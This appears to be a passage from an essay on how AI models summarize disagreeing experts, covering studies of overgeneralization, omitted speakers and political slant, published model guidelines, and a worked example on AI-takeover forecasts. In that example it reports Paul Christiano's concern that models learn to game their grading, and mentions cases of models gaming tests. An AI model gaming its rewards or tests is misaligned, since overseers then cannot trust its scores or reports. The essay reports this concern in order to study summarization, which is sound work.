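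A newer but much smaller test found less serious problems. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of those questions. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehood behind the sensitive political questions. But the chatbots were inconsistent about giving sources for claims, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

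### Findings that grow in the summary

Models make a similar mistake with research when a result about the people in one study becomes a claim about people in general. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of these things:

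- described a whole category without a number or a word like "many", as in "the drug is safe";
- put a result into the present tense, so that "patients fainted" became "patients faint";
- recommended an action, such as prescribing the drug.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarized all 100, 65 of the summaries contained one, and 80 did when the prompt included an instruction to avoid inaccuracies. Across the models, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with simply asking for a summary. The Claude models broadened conclusions least.

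Peters and Chin-Yee also reported that models' summaries were nearly five times more likely to contain broad conclusions than those by the expert writers of a medical digest. That number is an odds ratio (4.85), which exaggerates the difference if readers take it as a ratio of probabilities. For example, if 40% of the human summaries contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at 76%, about twice the human rate.

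The study measured faithfulness to the original wording, so some of the broader conclusions may be true. The models it tested are from early 2025 or before, but newer ones may have the same tendency. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues asked 432 people and two models to rate one-sentence research findings. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated unqualified statements such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" as more widely applicable and more credible than laypeople did, and laypeople rated them higher than most scientists did.

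Broadening experts' claims can make them seem to disagree when they don't. Suppose one researcher reports that patients aged 50 to 65 did not faint more often on a blood-pressure drug, and another reports that patients over 75 fainted twice as often. Both can be right. But if a summary turns these results into "the drug doesn't cause fainting" and "the drug causes fainting", the researchers seem to contradict each other, and the reader can't see the age difference that would explain the results.

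### Speakers who disappear

A summary of many speakers can also leave some of them out. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates with 1,242 speeches in total. A different model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers measured how closely each reconstruction matched the original speech. If a reconstruction was empty or wrong, the summary had left out or misrepresented that speaker.

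Speakers in the middle of a debate scored lowest. In the researchers' statistical model, the expected score with Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 0.46 for the first speaker to 0.18 for one halfway through. Summaries by the two smallest models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, left out many of the middle speakers entirely. The problem was smallest with GPT-5. With the Claude models, people who spoke languages other than English also scored lower. Members of parties that weren't left of centre scored lower too, mainly because summaries left out more of what they said.

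Telling the model to "give equal attention to all speakers" had no significant effect on the bias against speakers in the middle of a debate. Breaking the task into steps worked better. The model first summarized each speech separately under fixed headings, including the speaker's position, arguments and proposals. It then combined the entries under each heading and wrote the final summary from those. For Claude Sonnet 4, this raised the expected score of a speaker halfway through a debate from 0.18 to 0.26, but lowered the first speaker's from 0.46 to 0.38.

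Such errors are hard to catch automatically. Cunningham and colleagues invented a debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts and Paul calls this a waste of money. A common measure of similarity in meaning gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped the two men's opinions and only 0.62 to a correct paraphrase. Scoring each speaker separately gave the swapped summary 0.50 and the correct paraphrase 0.56, which is the right order but a small difference. A summary can therefore score low because it uses different words, even if it misrepresents no one.

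A model that summarizes search results could leave out a cardiologist's view in the same way if her page comes fifth out of ten. It could guard against this by first noting who is speaking in each source, what they claim, why, and whom they got it from. These notes would also keep the professor's name attached to her opinion. But the model shouldn't aim to give experts equal space, because a survey of 3,000 cardiologists deserves more than one cardiologist's remark. Equal space makes more sense for members of a parliament, who have similar claims to be heard.

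### Ways to slant a source

Even a summary that includes everyone can favour one side through the way it describes them. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, list 38 techniques by which a model can slant a political answer while seeming neutral. Five concern sources, and all five could occur in the drug dispute:

| Technique | Example | View that gains |
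|---|---|---|
| Selective sourcing | Quoting three cardiologists who call the drug safe and none of the equally qualified ones who don't | The drug is safe |
| Biased labels | "A respected cardiologist" against "an online critic" | The drug is safe |
| Vague attribution | "Experts say that the drug is safe" | The drug is safe |
| False balance | Equal space for a warning that 5% of cardiologists endorse, without the percentage | The drug is dangerous |
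| False consensus | "Doctors agree that the drug is safe", when nobody has asked them | The drug is safe |

Labels are hard to get right because even accurate ones can slant a summary. "A professor of cardiology" and "a blogger without a medical degree" may both be accurate, but they draw attention to the blogger's weakest point and away from her strongest. A fairer label for the blogger would be "a blogger who calculated the rate from the trial's published figures". The summarizer should keep the professor's job title, because it bears on what the professor knows, but leave out praise such as "respected", which is the summarizer's opinion.

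To measure slant, Phan and colleagues gave models matching requests about 50 pairs of political opposites, such as gun control and gun rights. Another model judged whether the two answers used similar rhetoric, and the researchers also scored the answers for helpfulness. A public instruction from Anthropic on even-handedness raised Claude Opus 4.7's balanced-rhetoric score from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered its helpfulness score from 64.3% to 52.4%. Training, by contrast, improved both scores for a small model, Qwen3-14B, after about 1,000 examples.

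These scores combine all 38 techniques, so they don't show how often models use the five that involve sourcing. Most of the requests also asked for one-sided writing rather than a summary. Matching treatment is a questionable goal, too, when the evidence for the two sides differs. For example, one of the pairs is veganism and the carnivore diet. If studies support one diet's health claims better than the other's, treating those claims alike is false balance, which is on the researchers' own list of faults.

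### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Wikipedia ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for how their models should handle contested questions, and Wikipedia's volunteers have worked under similar rules for two decades.

OpenAI's Model Spec is its formal framework for model behaviour, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in the February 2025 version. Models should "assume an objective point of view" and present perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion, though users can change both defaults. OpenAI encourages thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, models may not steer users by selectively emphasizing or omitting important perspectives,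 so an answer on climate policy should include economic arguments as well as environmental ones.

The Spec tells models to state where the evidence supports or contradicts a factual claim, and not to give poorly supported views more standing than they deserve, so it doesn't require equal treatment of every claim. OpenAI has also tested its models for political bias. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* points out that these tests count personal political opinions and one-sided coverage as faults, but that the company never defines "bias". Without a definition, it is hard to tell whether coverage that favours one side is a fault or reflects the evidence.

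In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says that Claude should by default give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. This reticence is mainly for questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic adds that reticence doesn't excuse false balance, and that when the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly.

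Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors should represent all significant views in reliable sources, in proportion to each view's prominence in those sources, not among the public or editors. Views held by tiny minorities generally belong only in articles about those views. Wikipedia's style guide discourages phrases like "some people say" and words of praise such as "acclaimed". To write that most scientists hold a view, an editor needs a reliable source that states this directly, and can't infer a consensus from ten scientists' individual statements.

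The rules differ most on whether the writer may disagree with official experts. Suppose a drug regulator calls the blood-pressure drug safe for people over 75, but the blogger's calculation, which anyone can redo, suggests it isn't. A Wikipedia editor would report the regulator's position and would normally leave out the blogger, because she published the calculation herself. The editor may do simple arithmetic with published figures but may not conclude from it that the regulator is wrong until a reliable source says so.

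Under OpenAI's rules, a model could tell the user that the trial's figures seem to conflict with the regulator's conclusion. The Spec has no exemption for official bodies, but it emphasizes describing what reliable sources support. Anthropic goes further in its constitution, which lists disagreeing with experts among the things that may take courage when seeking the truth. According to a training document for Claude that became public in late 2025, the model's confidence should match the evidence, even if this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies.

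Wikipedia's rule suits a site where anyone can edit and nobody can verify an editor's expertise, but it is slow. In 1980 it would have given most of the space to palaeontologists who doubted that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. A model can do more than an editor because it can show its calculation and answer questions about it, but it will sometimes be wrong when it contradicts a regulator.

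The better a regulator's record, the stronger a model's reasons should be before it declares the regulator wrong. Suppose a drug has an even chance of being safe, and the regulator is 19 times as likely to approve a safe drug as an unsafe one. Approval then raises the chance of safety to 95%. If the fainting figures are 10 times as likely for an unsafe drug as for a safe one, the chance falls to 66%, and the model should report a conflict without declaring the regulator wrong. If they are 100 times as likely, the chance falls to 16%. These calculations assume that the approval and the fainting figures are independent evidence. If the regulator examined the same figures before approving the drug, the model should consider why the regulator approved it anyway. In every case, the summary should give the official position so that readers who trust the regulator more than the model can follow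 it.

### A worked example: when AI will become powerful or dangerous

Experts disagree widely about how soon AI will become very powerful or dangerous. Statements from 2026 include these:

- Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, spoke in November at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The concern is that training rewards models for high scores and not for actually helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.
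- Anthropic (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, reported that 91% of the employees who answered its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Among American adults the figure was 39%.
- The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens in this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

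A careless model could turn these into a single argument about dates:

> Experts are divided over how soon superhuman AI will arrive. Legendary AI pioneer Paul Christiano warns that AI will take over within three years, and 91% of insiders agree that the breakthrough will come by 2030. Skeptics say it won't happen until 2050.

This is better:

These forecasts are about different events, so their dates can't be compared directly. Paul Christiano, who helped develop a standard method of training AI and works on AI safety, said in November 2026 that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The concern is that training rewards models for scoring well instead of helping people, and that they are learning to cheat. In a survey by Anthropic, an AI company, 91% of the staff who replied expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults.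 In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked an outside panel about a much broader milestone, AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050. Neither survey result is about a takeover, so neither shows how many experts share Christiano's view.

The first sentence of the better version corrects the most serious error. All three statements could be true at once. An AI might make a Nobel-level discovery in 2029 and still be worse than good professionals in some occupations in 2045. It might also become dangerous without being able to do every job.

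The word "every" makes the panel's milestone very demanding. If AI had a 97% chance of reaching the standard in each of 100 occupations by some date, and those chances were independent, it would have about a 5% chance of reaching the standard in all 100. In reality, progress in different occupations would be correlated, so the true figure would be higher, but the last few occupations could still delay the milestone by years. The words "assuming it happens this century" also matter. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the milestone won't happen this century, and a median date of 2050 if it does, their overall chance of it happening by 2050 is only 40%. The poor summary also called the panel "skeptics", although half of the experts gave 2050 or an earlier date.

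The revised summary identifies the "insiders" as Anthropic's staff, because who they are affects how much weight their answers deserve. Anthropic's employees are worth listening to because they see models before the public does. But they tend to gain if people expect a lot from AI, and people who expect little from it are less likely to work there. The revision also drops "agree" because the staff answered a question about discoveries, not one about a takeover.

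The better version replaced "legendary", which was praise, with what Christiano has done. It also says that he works on AI safety. That experience is relevant, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to choose the field, so his concern is less surprising than a sales director's would be. The better version also changed "will take over" to "a high risk", which is closer to his words but still vague, since one listener might take it to mean 10% and another 60%. In 2023 Christiano had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, without a three-year limit. A longer summary could include this to give readers some idea of how his view has changed.

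The better version gives the reason for Christiano's warning, and readers can check part of it by looking for cases of models gaming their tests. Such cases would support the premise but wouldn't show that a takeover will follow. The panel's forecast date comes without reasons, so readers can judge it only by who was on the panel and how well similar panels have predicted. The summary also gives the month of the poll because the panel answered before OpenAI posted its 722 mathematics manuscripts in October, and some members might answer differently now.

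The last sentence of the better version is about how many people share the view. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He is a second expert who supports the view, but the organizers of a lecture series choose their speakers, so his agreement is little evidence of what the field thinks. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The question had no three-year limit, and the answers are now old.

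The better version is more than three times as long as the poor one. If the user wants only two sentences, a model could write: "Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. A panel of experts, asked instead when AI will beat top professionals at every mainly non-physical job, gave a median date of 2050 if it happens this century." This drops the survey of Anthropic's staff but still shows that the two forecasts answer different questions. To shorten a summary, a model should cut whole statements before it cuts the conditions that make the remaining ones accurate.

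### Whether the model should give its own view

Neither version includes the model's own view, and there are good reasons to add it. Someone deciding whether their father should take a drug needs an answer, not just a list of opinions. The model may also have done work that the reader can't easily repeat, such as redoing the blogger's sum. And its view affects which experts it includes and how it describes them, whether or not it states that view. A reader who knows that the model disagrees with the professor can check whether it has treated her unfairly.

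On the other hand, readers may adopt the model's view without weighing the experts. That would hurt them on questions where models judge arguments badly, such as the choice between research proposals in *TASTE*. A mistake by a model that many people use also spreads further than one person's mistake. If 1,000 doctors each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong about a drug, about 100 will be wrong, and patients who compare their doctors' answers will find out that doctors disagree. If the doctors all ask one model with the same 10% chance of error, there is a 10% chance that they all get the wrong answer and hear no other.

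Readers can also count the same evidence twice. A model that has read only the experts' statements is not another independent expert, so readers who have already weighed those statements shouldn't become more confident because the model agrees.

When experts disagree about AI, the developer of the model summarizing them has a stake in the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI gain if people believe AI will soon be very capable, and may lose if people believe it will soon be dangerous. The model's training may have favoured one answer even if its summary isn't deliberately biased, and a reader can't easily tell whether it did.

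Most of these objections are weaker if the model keeps its view separate from its report of the experts, gives its reasons, and states how sure it is and whether it has any evidence of its own. It should usually offer a view when the user asks for one or has to make a decision, and when it has checked something that settles a factual point. It has less reason to offer one when the experts differ over values, such as how much risk of fainting is worth a lower risk of a stroke. For the dispute about AI, a model could add after the summary:

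> A Nobel-level discovery by 2030 seems likely to me, because AI has already solved mathematics problems that had been open for years. I can't reliably estimate the chance of a takeover within three years. I have only public evidence, and the company that trained me sells AI.
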